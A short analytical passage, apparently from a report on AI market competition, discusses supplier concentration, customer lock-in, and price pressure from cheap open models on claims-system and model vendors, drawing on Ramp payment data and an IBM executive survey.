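No supplier served even half of the businesses in Ramp's October data, so most industries probably still contain firms that could gain from a rival's mistake. But two insurers that pay different suppliers may have bought the same claims product, and payment records would not show this. An industry in which most firms buy one specialised product could already meet the first condition without anyone outside it knowing.

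The evidence on suppliers is mixed. Specialist AI companies seem to have a weak hold on their customers, while companies that sell AI as part of office software have a stronger one. Most executives in IBM's survey admitted they didn't fully understand what they depended on, so they are unlikely to know which records and connections to ask for in a contract if they want to be able to switch suppliers.

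Price competition is clearest among models, where open ones cost far less than closed ones. But the model may be a small part of the cost of running a claims system, which also includes staff, integration and checking. An insurer can also often get the saving by changing the model inside its existing system. Cheap models therefore put much more pressure on model suppliers than on the companies that sell claims systems.

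Coding tools resemble consumer web browsers, since a developer can try a second one without giving up the first. Customer-service and claims systems are more like the internal programs that kept some organisations on Internet Explorer. Most of these systems are still too new for anyone to know whether competition can displace them.
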